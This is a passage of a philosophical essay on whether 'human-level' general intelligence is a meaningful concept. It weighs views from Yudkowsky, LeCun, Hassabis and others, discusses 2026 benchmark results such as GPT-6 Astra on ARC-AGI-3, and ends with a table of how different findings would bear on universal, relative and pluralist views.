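Humans may still be special in a way that doesn't depend on a scale. In *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page for If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that humans have built a technological civilisation and chimpanzees haven't. Chimpanzees don't write even bad scientific papers, so the difference is more than being worse at science. No one has found a failed nuclear reactor that *Homo erectus* tried to build, either. They conclude that human ancestors crossed some threshold after they separated from those of chimpanzees, and they use "human-level intelligence" to mean whatever lies beyond it.

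The threshold allows for minds with very different strengths. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens with technology like ours who are better than us at chess but worse at abstract mathematics, or who think more slowly but remember more. Such aliens would be past the threshold even if nobody could say whether they were more intelligent than us. So we can accept the threshold and still agree with Chilson and Schwitzgebel that there is no single scale of intelligence.

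The disagreement is over whether a sharp break separates narrow minds from general ones, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny. Humans have achieved enormously more than chimpanzees, but this doesn't directly measure the gap between their minds, because cumulative culture can turn a small difference in ability into a large difference in achievement. The long delay before farming also suggests that human societies may have crossed the threshold well after human brains were ready. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that something important changed, but their evidence doesn't show that the change was in individual minds.

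A defender of the relative view could use the threshold to avoid ranking minds, by asking what matters to every mind known to have built a civilisation rather than to the most capable one. But only humans are known to have built one, so the judgement would still rest on a single example. If Bostrom is right that humans are barely capable enough to start a civilisation, they may also be unrepresentative of minds that can.

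### How specialised humans are

Some researchers deny that humans have general intelligence at all. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that the usual view is circular because people define generality by what people can do, then present themselves as the best example of it. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but he is good at chess only by comparison with other people, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

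In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) lists tasks that computers can do but that he thinks no unaided person could learn. For example, computers can use a picture of the back of someone's eye to estimate whether they smoke, and can recover a password from the sound of typing.

He also quotes a thought experiment of LeCun's, in which someone cuts the nerve from one of a baby's eyes to the brain and reconnects its roughly one million fibres in a random order. The brain still receives all the same signals, but signals from neighbouring points in the image no longer arrive next to each other. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people do. Nobody has tried this, but his prediction is plausible, because the parts of the brain that process vision rely on neighbouring signals arriving together. A different kind of learner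 could do better by working out which fibres belong together from how often their signals match, since neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness. If the child couldn't use this information, the limit would lie in the human brain.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagrees and accuses LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argues that a brain could in theory learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They could have added that a cheap pocket computer with unlimited time and memory could also calculate anything computable, so this ability can't be what makes humans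 general.

Hassabis has a better argument. People may be poor at chess, but they invented it, along with science and airliners, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Their abilities evidently extend well beyond those tasks.

Much of this dispute goes away if generality is a matter of degree, because people can be specialised compared with all possible minds and still be the most general animals on Earth. Yampolskiy instead calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. No animal meets that standard, and probably no machine could. He suggests that an AI system could escape the no free lunch theorem by choosing among many algorithms, but a procedure for choosing algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem covers it too.

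*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that if human intelligence is mostly a collection of specialised skills, a machine made of millions of specialised modules should also count as generally intelligent. That seems fair, as long as the modules together cover a comparable range and the machine can handle tasks between them. Goldfeder and colleagues would rather drop the idea of generality and aim for systems that can learn to beat humans at anything important that humans do, while also doing useful things that humans can't. But their definition still mentions humans in every clause, which shows how hard it is to replace the human standard, even for people who think it rests on a mistake.

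### Whether humans are still the only example

Ravens and apes have some general intelligence, so humans were never strictly the only example of it. Whether any other known mind is comparably general to the human mind is an open question. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and two colleagues argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models are comparably general.

As Erika Johnson reports for the University of California, Chen and his colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. It also doesn't require a machine to work like a human brain. They then set out three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The middle level includes gold-medal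 results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and his colleagues think the best models have reached the first two levels, and that this is more than we ask of other people before we call them intelligent.

In the replies to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story noticed that the comment under discussion defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do, but later dismisses the demand for a body as human-centred. If human tasks set the standard, controlling a body seems to be one of them. The simplest fix is to drop the human-based definition. If general intelligence is instead the ability to reach many goals in many environments, a system without a body can have a good deal of it, but loses some for every goal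 that involves moving things around.

Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without intelligence. He thinks we can reasonably infer intelligence from what a person says because we know something about how people produce their answers. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully after learning that the shop also sells imitations. This explains well why the same behaviour can be weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine, but it doesn't show that language models are like the table. We can find out by setting them new tasks, which a table couldn't answer.

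In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro doubt that the usual tests are new enough, because developers often train models on material that closely resembles the tests, and the models then do worse in slightly different situations. The article also describes an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but they used different criteria, and the models gave confident answers where people withheld judgement because the evidence was thin. This misplaced confidence counts against the models, even if using different criteria does not, because it will lead to mistakes whenever the evidence is poor. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that existing tests leave out some of what general intelligence needs.

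The most extreme reply is that no machine could ever be generally intelligent. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that to build one, engineers would first have to model systems that mathematics can't adequately model. But even if nobody can model a human mind, someone might still build a general one, just as engineers built aircraft without an adequate model of a bird.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply to the *Nature* comment, criticizes the question. It argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. Recent results fit this description quite well.

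### The results in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, so the games answer Maudlin and Marcus better than an exam would. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September 2026, while humans can solve every game. ARC Prize obtained this score with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep.

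The comparison with humans needs some care. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. It is not the share of games solved. "Humans" may also mean many people together. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every task in the earlier ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two of the two to ten people who tried it, which doesn't imply that any single person could solve them all.

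A harness that preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories raised its score from 62.7 to 98.6 percent at the same effort setting. Its best score at any setting was 99.9 percent, and it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize still declines to call the model AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Mike Knoop, one of ARC Prize's founders, says the evidence is still lacking.

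The difference between the two harnesses works as a rough ablation of memory in one of the most capable systems known. At the low effort setting, Astra scored 98.0 percent with its earlier reasoning and 17.5 percent without it. The harnesses also differed in other ways, and the model could still write notes, but the result fits the argument that a general intelligence needs some way to keep information from the past.

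Astra is ahead of nearly everyone in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test whose most difficult problems are at research level. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an even stranger mix of abilities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits it with solving long-standing mathematical problems, yet it did badly at the benchmark's puzzle games until OpenAI let it keep its reasoning.

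So it isn't clear which known mind is the most capable. Astra beats nearly all people at research mathematics, but a ten-year-old can tidy a room, and Astra has no body to do it with. Even among language models, the leader depends on the list. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports rankings from a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In the week to 18 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the overall list, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the list for building web pages, with Astra second. (These votes record what users prefer, which is not quite the same as ability.)

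Under the relative view, therefore, the importance of childhood depends on which known mind is most capable. Childhood is important if humans are the most capable, because people who miss out on a normal one suffer lasting harm. It is unimportant if Astra is more capable, because Astra never had a childhood, although it learned from people who did. Childhood affects people the same way in either case, so we can study its effects without deciding which mind is more capable.

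### Findings that would change each view

Considering only the most capable mind known can also mean ignoring good evidence. Suppose biologists found an extraterrestrial animal that was somewhat less intelligent than people, had evolved separately, and couldn't reason without structured representations. This would be some of the best evidence ever found that minds in general need such representations. On the relative view, the discovery would change nothing, because humans would still be the most capable minds known.

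The table compares how people who hold each view should respond to four possible findings, assuming researchers can tell whether a mind is generally intelligent and whether it has the feature. A "more capable" mind here is one that does better at nearly everything, so it ranks higher under every reasonable weighting of abilities.

| Finding | Universal view | Relative view | Pluralist view |
|---|---|---|---|
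| A more capable mind lacks the feature | False for this feature | The feature stops counting as important | Gains support, unless the new mind's design turns out to be best for every task and environment |
| A more capable mind has the feature but loses nothing when researchers remove it | The feature isn't necessary for exercising intelligence, though it may be for acquiring it | The feature still counts if the leader only has to have it, but not if the leader has to depend on it | Fits the view, since minds of other designs may still need the feature |
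| An independent mind has the feature and needs it | Gains support, especially if the mind's design is very different from ours | No change, unless this mind is the new leader | Loses some support until someone finds a mind or environment in which the feature doesn't help |
| Someone proves that every mind of a certain kind must have the feature | True of every mind that meets the proof's assumptions | Unnecessary for those minds, because a new leader of that kind couldn't change the verdict | Has to accept that all those minds need the feature, though its form and its importance compared with other features may still vary |
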